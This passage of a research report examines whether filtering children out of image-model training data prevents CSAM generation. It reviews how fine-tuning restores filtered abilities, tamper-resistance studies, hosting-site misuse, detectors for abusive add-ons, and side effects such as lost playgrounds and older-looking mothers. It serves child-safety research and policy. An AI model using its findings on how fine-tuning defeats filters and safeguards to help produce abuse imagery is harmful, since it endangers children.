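A model trained without any pictures of people would have much more to learn, including what faces, hands and skin look like. The nearest real example is GLIDE (filtered), the small model that OpenAI released after removing pictures of people from its training data. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the dataset of that name, describes a version that volunteers fine-tuned on web pictures and that could draw people. The paper compares it with the version OpenAI released on three prompts, including one for a group of people standing in a street.

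Three prompts are too few for a measurement, and recognisable figures in a street are easier to draw than a convincing close-up. GLIDE (filtered) may also have learned from a few pictures of people that OpenAI's filter missed. Still, the example shows that removing all people from the training data doesn't make the loss of ability permanent. Removing them probably makes t1 longer, but nobody knows by how much. To meet the standard that Creţu and colleagues propose for open weights, the added time would have to approach the time needed to train a new model.

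### Newer evidence from image models

The closest independent test is *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026), which trained the same image model on datasets with different shares of unsafe pictures. Software judged what was unsafe, which included violence, hate, weapons and other categories as well as sexual content. About 1.2% of the original data was unsafe, and the model trained on it produced unsafe images 20.6% of the time on a set of mostly hostile prompts. Removing every picture the main classifier flagged lowered this to 16.6%.

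Friedrich and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered model on a small set of entirely safe photographs. Its rate of unsafe results rose by 8.7 percentage points, more than twice the reduction from filtering. This suggests that adapting a model for an innocent purpose can accidentally undo the benefit of filtering.

The switch to photographs may explain part of the rise. The original training pictures were all AI-generated, and a model trained from the start on filtered web photographs gave unsafe results 23.1% of the time. The experiment also did not try to restore a particular concept. It supports the view that filtering is fragile after release, but it can't confirm the figures for children.

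Another of its findings is more favourable to filtering. With the amount of training held constant, the results depended on the share of unsafe pictures, not their number, so removing a given share worked as well with 8 million pictures as with 1 million. If the same is true of children, a child filter may not get weaker as datasets grow, although Creţu and colleagues expect it to. That would help people deciding on a filter for a closed-weight model, but it wouldn't stop anyone from fine-tuning an open one.

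### Why filtering seems to last longer in some text models

The best-known evidence that the protection from filtering can survive fine-tuning comes from text models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as safeguards added after training did. It also cautions that researchers don't yet know which abilities filtering works for.

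Even that experiment is now disputed. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) re-examined its models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and argue that removing data, even completely, does not by itself guarantee slow relearning.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also found that filtered text models can quickly learn what was filtered out. They removed the most medical fifth of a collection of educational web text and trained models of up to about a billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) on the rest. After fine-tuning on about 100,000 tokens (word fragments), roughly one part in 200,000 of its original training, the largest filtered model predicted the text of medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. Some of this improvement may come from learning the style of medical writing, which is easier to pick up than medicine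 itself.

When the researchers also trained a model to do badly on medical text, relearning took about 20 times as much data as it did after filtering alone. That was still only about one ten-thousandth of the original training data.

Casper and colleagues observe that, across research on text models, filtering seems to last when it removes an entire field of science or engineering, but not when it targets niche topics or simpler tendencies such as toxic language. The ability to draw a child seems closer to the second group. Expertise in a science depends on many facts that must be learned separately, whereas a child's appearance is a variation on something the model already draws well, and each new picture shows much of it at once. The results for biological hazards are therefore a poor reason to expect a child filter to remain effective after the weights are released.

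Kale and colleagues call resistance to harmful fine-tuning "imperative" and list it as an unsolved problem. Methods for building this resistance often require training on the material they are meant to block, and the law generally forbids developers from training on CSAM.

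## Whether filtering is still worth doing for open-weight models

Creţu and colleagues agree with Kamachee and colleagues that fine-tuning can restore what filtering removed from an open-weight model. They disagree about how much that matters, partly because Creţu and colleagues ask how long one determined attacker would need (about an hour), while Kamachee and colleagues ask how many people will make the effort.

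### The case for friction

Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards on new models are worthwhile even though unsafe models are already in circulation. They call the opposing view, that such safeguards are now pointless, the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They say that many of the people who make fake sexual images are teenagers, and that small obstacles put off a lot of casual users. They compare this with online piracy. Anyone persistent can find a pirated film, but in research they cite, removing pirate links from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%.

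The comparison with film piracy probably overstates the benefit for CSAM. Someone who might pirate a film can pay for it instead, but someone who wants CSAM has no legal substitute and may search harder.

The friction argument also has a weakness, because one person can retrain a filtered model and share the result. The remaining friction then depends on how easily others can find the altered copies, which is largely up to the sites that host them.

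### Where misuse gathers

Kamachee and colleagues studied which open-weight video models people use for sexual content. In October 2025 they picked the ten most relevant model families, each with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month. They searched for each family's name on six Reddit forums, three for ordinary AI art and three for sexual material, and on two sites that share or archive models. Then they compared each family's share of the ordinary results with its share of the sexual ones.

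Two families accounted for 86% of the results on the sexual forums, compared with 40% on the ordinary ones. On the model sites, one family accounted for 62% of the sexual results and 41% of the ordinary ones.

This is good evidence that misuse is concentrated in a few models, but weaker evidence about why. In a separate count of videos on one site, the leading model family accounted for 94% of the sexual videos and 91% of the ordinary ones, so its large share of the sexual videos mostly reflects its large share of all videos there. Its developer had also reported filtering inappropriate content out of all its training data, but gave no details and did not reply when the researchers asked for some.

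That complicates the claim that misuse concentrates in models released without data curation. Four of the ten developers mentioned curating their data. Three of their model families had a smaller share of the sexual results than of the ordinary ones on every platform the researchers checked, while the fourth, the leading family, had a larger share on every platform. Of the six families whose developers mentioned no curation, three had a larger share of the sexual results on at least one platform. These numbers are too small to support a conclusion, especially since a developer may filter its data without reporting it.

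The counts have other limits, most of which Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge. Search results show how often people mention or tag a model, not how many people misuse it. The researchers could not search for CSAM, so they used sexual content in general as a stand-in, which includes cartoons and videos that consenting adults made of themselves.

Four of the developers' reports mentioned data curation, each in less than a paragraph. One developer described safeguards added after training, and one described tests for sexual content. No developer reported testing a model after fine-tuning, although altered versions cause much of the harm. The researchers wrote to all ten developers and received one brief reply. As a result, outsiders can't tell whether the leading model family's filter was weak from the start or whether users retrained the model.

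### Three image models from 2022

Three image models released within eight months in 2022 allow a closer comparison, because they combined filtering and access differently. The last two rows use Kamachee and colleagues' counts from one model-sharing site.

| Model | Sexual images filtered from the data? | Weights | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | Yes | Closed | No known use at scale for intimate images of particular people |
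| The generation before Stable Diffusion 2 | Not effectively | Open | More than 179,000 search results for sexual images; 37,075 altered models for sexual content |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | Open | 128 search results; 186 altered models |

DALL-E 2's provider filtered the training data and also checked prompts and pictures, so the model's record can't show which measure mattered. The two open models make a better comparison because the same company released them three months apart and users could alter either one.

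People made 199 times as many altered models for sexual content from the unfiltered generation as from the filtered one, but they also made far more ordinary ones. Kamachee and colleagues report 0.49 sexual models for each ordinary one in the unfiltered generation and 0.20 in the filtered one. That implies about 76,000 ordinary models against 930, or roughly 80 times as many. Most of the 199-fold difference therefore reflects hobbyists abandoning the filtered generation for all purposes. Relative to ordinary models, sexual ones were about two and a half times as common in the unfiltered generation.

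The filter may have led some people to abandon the model, because it made the model worse at drawing people. The loss of ordinary users would then be a drawback of filtering.

The main problem with treating this as an experiment is that nobody had to switch to the filtered model. The company couldn't recall the earlier generation, so anyone who wanted sexual images could keep using it. The counts show that the filtered model contributed little to misuse, but not that total misuse fell.

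If only one developer filters, people will mostly switch to a comparable unfiltered model as long as one is available. Filtering should achieve more if several developers keep doing it, because the old unfiltered models will gradually fall behind in quality. Someone could still retrain a newer model to draw children, but that takes more effort than using one that already can.

Closed weights don't guarantee a record like DALL-E 2's either. In November 2025, Kamachee and colleagues checked a closed video generator from xAI, the company behind Grok, that deliberately allowed sexual content. It made up a smaller share of the results on the sexual forums than on the ordinary ones. Weeks later, users of Grok's image-editing tool were making up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour.

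### Why filtering held up better in a language model

The most encouraging evidence for filtering open-weight models comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was 8% to 9% of the documents. A milder version sent some of those documents to a classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. This two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

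The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on two passes through 24,453 documents about the missing subject, which took about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models that relied on safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge, but in the image experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, fine-tuning on harmless photographs cancelled the filter's benefit.

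The contrast with child filtering comes partly from the different standards the studies use. The attack on the language models took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues call this a success because other safeguards fail much sooner. They concede that it isn't much, since anyone able to run a hundred steps can run thousands more with little extra effort. Casper and colleagues estimate that such attacks cost perhaps tens of dollars. Creţu and colleagues want retraining to take about as much effort as building a new model, and the 17 hours of resistance demonstrated so far falls well short of that.

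Still, the filtered image models relearned to draw children in under an hour. The difference may come from how much there is to learn, since a few pictures show most of what a child or a cartoon creature looks like, while a field of science takes many documents. Closeness to what a model already knows can't be the whole explanation, because the model in Creţu and colleagues' test learned a cartoon creature just as easily, even though nothing in its training data closely resembled it.

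Glarou and Jaggi's filtered text models caught up quickly in medicine, but this may not conflict with O'Brien and colleagues' result. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues scored answers to questions.

The supply of training material may matter even more than how much the model has to learn. O'Brien and colleagues expect that getting good data will be the main obstacle for anyone trying to restore dangerous knowledge. The biology documents they used were part of a set of research materials that cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Ordinary photographs of children are easy to find, so an attacker would have enough of them even if an image model needed as much retraining as a language model.

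The filtered language models could still answer questions about the missing subject when given a passage containing the answer. Image models trained without children probably have a similar weakness, because a user can upload a photograph of a child for the model to edit. O'Brien and colleagues blocked the use of such passages with another safeguard added after training, but none of their defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

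### Users who never alter the model

Many people use open-weight models without modifying them and don't want to make anything illegal. Filtering the training data could protect them from illegal pictures they did not ask for.

In *Systematic Analysis of the Unintentional CSAM-Generation-Potential of Text-to-Image Models*, Göller and Steinebach (2026) measured this risk in six well-known models. They asked for adults in every prompt, but all six models produced some people whom age-estimation software classified as under 18. According to ATHENE, a German research centre, the test covered 400,000 erotic images, and the share of problematic pictures reached 36% in the worst case.

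The 36% is a maximum, not an average, and software judged the ages. Age estimators are often wrong by five or six years, so a human viewer would take some of those "minors" for young adults. But measurement error is unlikely to explain everything, given the number of pictures and the fact that all six models were affected. A user who asks only for adults can end up with an illegal file.

Removing adult sexual content from the training data should reduce this risk by making a model worse at producing erotic images in general. Child filtering looks more suitable for a developer who wants to keep adult content. Creţu and colleagues' filtered models drew older-looking people even when the prompt asked for a child, so they should be less likely to draw a child unprompted. Nobody has measured this, and it may not be true, because the filter tends to leave teenagers in the data and they are the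 most likely to appear by mistake.

Protecting users who aren't trying to defeat the filter is a better reason to filter an open-weight model than the hope of stopping a determined offender. Fine-tuning is much less of a problem for these users, who lose the protection only if they load a version that someone else has altered. The developer also has few other ways to protect them, because it can't make sure that they leave a check on finished pictures switched on.

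### Safeguards added after training

Developers can also try to remove a concept from a finished model, which is called unlearning. This costs far less than filtering the data and retraining, but most unlearning methods only suppress the concept, and clever prompts or a little fine-tuning can bring it back.

Some newer methods are designed to make models resist retraining. Kamachee and colleagues describe one for image models that withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content while still letting the model learn from harmless pictures. If that result held up, it would answer the main objection to filtering training data for open-weight models.

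Defences against further training may not hold up. Casper and colleagues found that inventors often report that their defences resist thousands of training examples or more, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred training steps. Methods that survive longer tend to damage the model's general abilities. Most of this research concerns language models, but it is a good reason to wait for outside tests before relying on any such method for images.

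Combining a filter with a later safeguard can still be worthwhile. In *Deep Ignorance*, the combination resisted some attacks better than either part alone. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly disabled the later safeguard, but the effect of the filter remained.

A developer can also release a model in stages. Casper and colleagues suggest offering it first as a hosted service, and Kamachee and colleagues add a stage in which users can fine-tune the hosted model before anyone can download it. The developer then learns what people try to do with the model while there is still time to fix or withdraw it. With a child-filtered model, the developer would also learn how quickly fine-tuning on ordinary customers' pictures restores the ability to draw children. Staging would delay the release, though, and small developers may not be able to afford the hosting.

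### What hosting sites do now

Altered copies cause most of their harm once other people can find them, so the sites that distribute models are an obvious place to intervene. Thorn calls hosting and search "untapped chokepoints", because the companies that run them don't consistently check what users upload. Companies in its programme say they have removed hundreds of models built to make abuse images, but Thorn did not verify those reports.

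Add-ons are small files of changes to a model's weights, which users load on top of the original model. Their number makes the problem difficult. One site reported that users trained 446,000 of them there in 2024. In January 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched two large sites for terms that often serve as code for abusive models and got more than 26,000 results. Many of these will be innocent, because the terms also have ordinary meanings.

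Sites mostly rely on what uploaders write about their own files, according to *What Lurks Within?* (2025). In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) looked at 63,288 add-ons on one large site and found detailed training records for only 21%. The records depended mainly on which software the uploader had used, and an uploader with something to hide can omit or falsify them.

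Image models can run with little checking on Hugging Face, one of the largest sites for sharing AI models. Visitors can try models in the browser through the site's "Spaces". In June 2026, the nonprofit AI Forensics asked each of the nine models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. Seven did so at the first plain request, according to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). Only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking finished pictures.

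AI Forensics also set up its own editing Spaces, which recorded requests but never produced a picture and were not advertised as tools for sexual content. They received 1,081 submissions in a week, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. About 73% were sexual, and 6.7% of those, or roughly 50, targeted a minor. Some people may have tried again when they got no picture, so there were probably fewer people than requests.

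Hugging Face's rules already prohibit such material. But 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users moved thousands of models of real people there in 2025 after a rival site banned them. A ban on one site is therefore less effective than it seems unless other sites enforce their own.

Hugging Face can control its Spaces more easily than its downloads, because models in Spaces run through the site. It could check prompts and finished pictures there, as the provider of a closed model does, and AI Forensics recommends this, according to IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*. In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically finds Spaces able to make intimate images. Such a test is lawful only with adult subjects, so it can't directly show what a model would do with a child.

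Officials reacted within days. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter questioning what, if anything, the company was doing to protect women and children. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's high commissioner for children referred the findings to the European Commission, a French police reporting service and the media regulator.

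### Checking a model without making a picture

A site that wants to screen uploaded add-ons for the ability to produce CSAM can't test them by generating images, because those images could be illegal. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, instead load each add-on into the model it modifies, feed the model random noise without a prompt, and record the network's internal numbers as it processes the noise. They never run the part that would turn the result into a picture. They average the numbers over many samples of noise to get a profile of what the add-on changes, then train a simple classifier to tell the profiles of different kinds of add-on apart.

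The researchers tested this on add-ons for three image models. They took about 1,000 ordinary and adult sexual add-ons from a public site, and accessed add-ons specialised for CSAM through organisations with legal authority to hold them. The method identified all 18 CSAM add-ons for one model, all 34 for another and all 74 for the third. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the ordinary add-ons for two of the models and 4.2% for the other. It also flagged 2% to 4% of the adult sexual add-ons, and the researchers suspect that some of those had been trained on CSAM.

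This is the only one of these checks that anyone has tested on actual CSAM add-ons instead of a stand-in. It found 18 out of 18, which is impressive, but the samples are small. A method that catches only 85% of CSAM add-ons would still find all 18 about one time in twenty.

False alarms would be a bigger practical problem. Suppose that a site receives 100,000 add-ons, of which 100 are specialised for CSAM. Even if the method caught all 100, a false positive rate of 1% would mean that it also flagged about 1,000 innocent add-ons, so only about one in eleven flagged add-ons would be specialised for CSAM. At a rate of 4%, it would be about one in 41. The real share of add-ons specialised for CSAM is probably small too. A site could reasonably hold a flagged add-on for review, but it shouldn't ban or report someone because of the flag alone.

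Africa and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, developed a check that needs less computation because it examines the add-on's weights without running the model. They used age as a harmless proxy and trained add-ons on synthetic faces of children, young people and adults. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their detector scored 0.993 at telling the three groups apart. It still scored 0.96 for children when an add-on concealed what it had learned. On 627 add-ons about unrelated subjects, such as birds and textures, it made no high-confidence errors.

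An add-on that draws children is not by itself a sign of abuse, though, because an illustrator might make one for a picture book. Africa and colleagues did not test their detector on add-ons that involved sexual content, so they can't say how well it would find ones that combine such content with children.

The age check could be more useful for a child-filtered model, because any add-on that teaches such a model about children undoes the filter. The developer could forbid these add-ons in its licence, and a hosting site could look for them without having to decide whether each one is abusive. Some illustrators would lose an add-on they had a good reason to make, but they could use a different model. Nobody has tried this arrangement. It would at least preserve the friction that Kamachee and colleagues value, because each offender would have to retrain the model themselves or find someone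 who shares the result privately.

Both methods examine one add-on at a time. Suriyakumar and colleagues looked only for add-ons trained directly on abusive material, and their method may miss an ability that comes from combining several innocent-looking add-ons. Kale and colleagues want companies to use other signals, such as file metadata, and to employ enough people to handle the volume of uploads.

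Hosting sites cannot check an add-on that someone makes at home and never uploads, but investigators may later find it on a seized computer, and the same methods could help them. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that investigators may have to prove that someone specialised a model for making CSAM, and that a test that generates no pictures could provide evidence of this, so they would not have to produce more abuse images.

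## What a filtered model can no longer draw well

Even a perfect child filter would leave illustrators, teachers and parents, as well as offenders, with a model that can't draw children. Filtering can also make the model worse at drawing subjects that nobody meant to remove.

### Ordinary reasons to draw children

People need pictures of children for storybooks, school leaflets, family scenes and health information. Hospitals use picture books to prepare young patients for treatment. *Understanding nursing students' acceptance of generative AI-assisted e-picture book creation* reports that one team took about six months to make picture books about intravenous injections by conventional means. AI can shorten that work for nurses who can't draw.

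*Applications, Challenges, and Prospects of Generative Artificial Intelligence Empowering Medical Education* describes how medical teachers use general image tools to make clinical pictures when privacy rules prevent them from using real ones. Some of those pictures have to show a child. In *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients*, Wiegand, Jung and colleagues (2025) used four popular image services to generate 9,060 pictures of patients with 29 diseases, including pyloric stenosis, a narrowing of the stomach's outlet that mainly affects babies. They then compared the pictures with the people who get those diseases. For 14 diseases with a typical age, sex or ethnicity, the best service got the basic facts right for nine of them and the worst for two.

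Wiegand and colleagues think the main cause is that the training data contains few pictures of actual patients. Filtering out children would make that shortage worse for childhood diseases.

Stock libraries are another sign of demand. In *Representation Matters*, Dinour and Shefchik (2024) studied the most relevant 2% of the breastfeeding and lactation pictures in Adobe's stock library, which was 2,284 pictures out of roughly 114,000. Photographers would be unlikely to supply so many if nobody bought them. The uses are clearly real, though none of these sources shows what share of all AI pictures includes children.

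A leaky filter may frustrate these users more than it does an offender, because an offender needs only one success, while the illustrator of a picture book needs a child of the right age on every page. At the success rates in the glasses test, one picture of a child would take about 4.5 attempts on average with the filtered CC3M model and 1.3 without the filter. A book with 24 pictures would take about 109 attempts instead of 31. The children would also look about 15 on average, too old for a story about starting nursery school.

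### Playgrounds, mothers and women

Creţu and colleagues measured the unintended losses on three subjects that often appear with children: "playground", "mother" and "woman". For each dataset, they compared the unfiltered model, the filtered model from their main tests, and a third model trained on data screened by a filter with a lower false positive rate.

Each model drew each subject 50 times from a one-word prompt naming the subject. The researchers used the same 50 sets of starting noise for every model, and at least three people rated each picture. For playgrounds, raters scored their confidence that the picture showed one from −3 to 3. For the other two subjects, they judged whether the picture showed a woman of 18 or over, how old the oldest person looked, and whether the picture looked like a photograph.

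The table gives the differences from the unfiltered model. "No clear change" means that the difference could easily be chance.

| Subject and measure | CC3M, main filter | CC3M, fewer false positives | LAION-Face, main filter | LAION-Face, fewer false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground: confidence that the picture shows one | No clear change | −0.92 | −2.28 | −1.78 |
| Mother: apparent age, in years | +12.5 | +13.6 | +8.8 | No clear change |
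| Mother: odds of looking like a painting or doll | No clear change | 3.6 times | 3.7 times | 3.4 times |
| Woman: apparent age, in years | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Woman: odds of looking like a painting or doll | No clear change | No clear change | 2.2 times | No clear change |

The largest loss was in pictures of playgrounds from models trained on LAION-Face. The main filter lowered raters' confidence that these pictures showed a playground by 2.28 points. It lowered their confidence that a picture showed a child in glasses, the filter's intended target, by slightly less, 2.06 points.

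Creţu and colleagues suggest that the two datasets differ because of who is in the pictures. Every LAION-Face picture has a detectable face, and the faces at a playground usually belong to children, so the filter probably removed most of the playground pictures. About 58% of CC3M pictures show no people at all, so the filter would have left plenty of pictures of empty playgrounds for the model to learn from.

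Koltermann reports that unfiltered models often drew a mother with a baby. The filtered models left out the babies, as intended, but also drew women who looked about 9 to 12 years older. The likely reason is that mothers of small children are mostly young and photographs of them often include the child, so removing those photographs leaves a larger share of older women among the pictures captioned "mother".

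This loss looked like an improvement on one of the measures. On CC3M, raters became about a point more confident that the "mother" pictures showed an adult woman, probably because the pictures no longer included a child. A picture of a 50-year-old woman on her own counts as a complete success on that measure, but it would be a poor illustration for a leaflet about newborns.

The filtered LAION-Face model also drew fewer convincing photographs of women. For a typical rater, the share of "mother" pictures that looked like a painting or a doll rose from about 22% to 50%, and the share of "woman" pictures from about 30% to 48%. The "woman" result is the weakest in the table and only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. With more than two dozen comparisons, one or two would probably pass by chance.

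According to the paper's introduction, filtered models have trouble producing young women when prompted for "woman" or "mother", but the detailed results support this only for "mother".

The researchers also noticed more head coverings on the mothers drawn by filtered models, though they did not count them. If this impression is right, filtering can change which cultures or religions a model associates with motherhood.

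The researchers tested three subjects, chosen for their link to children, so the results can't show how many other subjects a filter affects. They did not test fathers, classrooms, toys or birthday parties, which are obvious candidates.

### Why average quality scores miss these losses

Developers usually check a model's quality with a single score. Creţu and colleagues used one that compares a large batch of generated pictures with real pictures of the same things, and a lower score is better. They calculated it on four sets of test pictures for each of two training datasets, which gave eight comparisons between filtered and unfiltered models.

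Only two scores changed significantly, both on CC3M, where the filtered model did about 3% worse on one collection and 5% worse on another. On LAION-Face, none of the four scores changed significantly, even though that was the dataset on which the filtered model had largely stopped drawing recognisable playgrounds. A subject that makes up a tiny share of the test pictures can disappear from a model's output without affecting the average score much.

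An experiment by Friedrich and colleagues shows how insensitive such scores can be. Removing the 1.2% of pictures that their classifier considered unsafe had no measurable effect on three standard quality scores, but neither did cutting the whole dataset from 7.9 million pictures to 100,000. One score improved slightly after that cut, although a different measure suggested that the model's pictures had become much less varied. The unchanged scores are therefore weak evidence that the safety filter did the model no harm, and the researchers did not test how well the model drew individual subjects. Their filter also removed far less than the 27% that the main child filter removed from CC3M.

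A developer can find these losses by using the playground test's method. Generating fifty pictures per subject from each model and hiring a few raters costs very little compared with training. The subjects should come from what customers ask for and include, as a check, some that rarely appear with children. According to Koltermann, Creţu wants companies to assess such side effects and publish the results along with their safety tests.

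### Fewer false positives and larger datasets

Some of the damage could come from the filter removing harmless pictures by mistake. Tests of this using filters with fewer false positives had mixed results.

On LAION-Face, the more precise filter eliminated most of the age shift in mothers and the excess of painted-looking women, so much of that damage probably came from wrongly removing pictures without children. Generated playgrounds hardly improved, which makes sense if the missing training pictures showed children on swings, because even a perfectly accurate filter would remove those.

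On CC3M, the more precise filter appeared to cause a new problem, with raters becoming less confident in the playgrounds. Mothers also looked like paintings or dolls more often, but this may not be new, since the main filter had already raised the odds 2.4 times, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance.

The result for playgrounds is harder to explain, because the more precise filter removed fewer harmless pictures overall. The way it used captions may be the reason. The main filter searched captions for words that refer to children, while the more precise one for CC3M used a language model to judge from the caption whether the picture probably contained a child. The language model might well judge that a playground picture contains a child even if the caption mentions none, and the filter would then remove a picture of an empty playground. The researchers did not test this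 explanation, and with only one image model per filter, the result could also be partly due to chance.

Creţu and colleagues expect that a model trained on a larger filtered dataset would draw playgrounds again, because more pictures of them would pass the filter. They don't expect more data to restore the original mix of images, because the filter would leave the same proportions in a larger dataset.

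Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of mothers, 800 with a child and 200 without. These counts are invented, but the filter's error rates were measured on CC3M pictures of people. The filter misses 6.1% of the pictures with a child, leaving 49, and wrongly removes 35% of the others, leaving 130. The share of mothers shown with a child falls from 80% to 27%. The share would be the same if the dataset were a hundred times larger. A model trained on the larger dataset would have plenty of pictures of mothers to learn from, but it would still usually draw a mother without a child.

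Removing a concept from a trained model can cause similar damage. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) describes how erasing "man" from a model also made it worse at drawing women, because the model's representations of the two overlap.

### How DALL-E 2's filters removed women

The first clear case of this problem came from filters for sexual and violent pictures, not for pictures of children. In 2022, OpenAI tested the filters it had built for DALL-E 2 by training two smaller models with identical settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit and violent material. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost exclusively men.

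OpenAI then counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The filters used only the images, so the captions were a separate check on what the filters had removed. "Woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent.

If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have dropped from 50% to about 48% of their combined uses. That change is small compared with the near disappearance of female chief executives. Either the filter removed far more women from some subjects than from others, or the model amplified a small imbalance. Either way, counting common words would understate the effect on a particular subject.

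OpenAI offered two explanations for the loss of women. The original data may have shown women in sexualised settings more often than men, and the classifiers may have been biased. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, found strong evidence of bias in other classifiers. They ran three adult-content classifiers on harmless pictures of people from CC3M. One, which LAION had published alongside LAION-5B, flagged 18.5% of the pictures of women and 0.7% of those of men.

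The sample had about 1.75 pictures of men for every picture of women, and removing the flagged pictures would have raised the ratio to about 2.1. Many of the flagged women were eating, playing sport or posing for a camera. Leu and colleagues found that the part of a picture that influenced this classifier most was usually a woman's face, in one case right beside a man with much more bare skin.

The other two classifiers also flagged women more often, but by much smaller margins of 1.0 and 1.4 percentage points. A developer can therefore avoid much of this bias by auditing several classifiers before choosing one. OpenAI later loosened its filters for DALL-E 3, partly to restore images of women to the training data.

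### How OpenAI corrected the balance

For DALL-E 2, OpenAI kept the filters and tried to correct the imbalance during training. The idea was to make each remaining picture count for more if the filters had removed many others like it. The method works as follows:

1. Compare how often selected words appear in the captions before and after filtering, to find out which subjects have lost the most pictures.
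2. Draw equal numbers of pictures from the unfiltered and filtered datasets, and train a classifier to estimate which of the two each picture came from.
3. For every picture in the filtered dataset, divide the estimated probability that it came from the unfiltered set by the probability that it came from the filtered set. The result is a multiplier.
4. During training, multiply the picture's loss (the measure of the model's error on it) by that number, which has much the same effect as showing the picture more or less often.

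For example, if the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set, the multiplier is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Pictures of that kind are four times as common in the unfiltered data, so each one left after filtering has to count four times.

OpenAI illustrates the principle with cats and dogs. Suppose a dataset contains 100 pictures of each, and a filter removes 50 cat pictures and 75 dog pictures. A model trained on the remaining 50 cats and 25 dogs would draw cats twice as often as dogs. Doubling the loss on each dog picture restores the balance.

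The formula gives the same answer. Dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered set and 1/3 of the filtered one, so the multiplier for a dog is:

(1/2) / (1/3) = 1.5

Cats make up 1/2 of the first set and 2/3 of the second, so the multiplier for a cat is:

(1/2) / (2/3) = 0.75

A dog therefore counts twice as much as a cat. The 25 dogs count as 37.5 pictures, and so do the 50 cats.

OpenAI deliberately used a simple classifier in the second step, because a very powerful one could learn exactly which pictures the filter removes. It would then classify each picture with certainty instead of recognising broad groups such as "dogs".

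The correction worked well on OpenAI's own measures. After more training with the multipliers, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples the company had found. The multipliers brought the frequencies of "man" and "woman" each to within about 1% of their original values, and moved most of the other words OpenAI checked closer to their original frequencies.

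The method restores the balance of the original data, including any bias in it. The unfiltered model also drew more male chief executives than female ones, so even a perfect correction would have left that smaller bias. The method also can't replace lost variety. If only a few pictures of playgrounds remain, counting each one ten times doesn't show the model any others.

### Why the same correction could undo a child filter

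The following argument is against using this method to bring back the playgrounds and young mothers that a child filter removes. It is inferred from the published numbers, not from a test.

The correction method gives the largest multipliers to the pictures most similar to those the filter removed. After child filtering, these are the pictures of children that the detector missed. The method doesn't distinguish accidental losses from intended ones, so it would counteract the removal of children as well as the loss of playgrounds.

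In CC3M, children appear in about 7.1% of the original pictures and about 0.6% of those left after filtering. If the classifier in the second step could recognise children as a group, each remaining picture of a child would get a multiplier of about 12. The 9,800 residual images would then count as about 117,000, or 7.1% of the filtered dataset, the same share as before filtering. The developer would have paid for the filter and lost more than a quarter of the data, and the model would still be trained on pictures of children as often as before, though on fewer different ones.

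A weaker classifier would do less harm but also repair less. To bring back playgrounds, it has to favour pictures that resemble the removed playground pictures, and the closest matches are those with a child in the background that the filter missed. Even a multiplier of three would make the residual images count as about 29,000 images.

One experiment supports the concern that making leftover pictures count more restores what a filter suppressed. Friedrich and colleagues took a dataset in which 1.2% of the pictures were unsafe and added copies of those pictures until they made up 5%. The share of the model's results that were unsafe rose from 20.6% to 25.5%. The copying also changed the mix of unsafe categories, which may explain part of the rise. Doubling the length of training had almost no effect, but it left the share of unsafe pictures unchanged, whereas making leftover pictures count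 more raises their share.

The missed pictures could also create a privacy problem. OpenAI found that its earlier models sometimes reproduced training images almost exactly, and that all of these images had many near-copies in the data. Since a multiplier works much like repetition, a large one might make a model more likely to reproduce a photograph of a real child. The risk may be small for photographs, because nearly all the reproduced images were simple graphics.

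OpenAI's own correction was less exposed to this problem. The company had tuned its filters to miss very little, so few of the targeted pictures should have remained to receive a large multiplier. A child filter that misses 6% to 13% of the pictures it targets leaves far more of them in the training data.

A developer could limit the damage by never giving a picture of a young-looking person a multiplier above one. But finding those pictures requires a detector, which would probably miss many of the children the first detector missed.

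A safer repair would be to add pictures instead of changing how much the existing ones count. A developer could license a few thousand photographs of empty playgrounds and of women in their twenties and thirties, and have people check each one for children, which is affordable at that scale. This might repair what the model draws for "playground", and might make mothers look younger again. It could not bring back a mother holding her baby, because a model can't draw that scene without drawing a child.

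### What removing adult content costs instead

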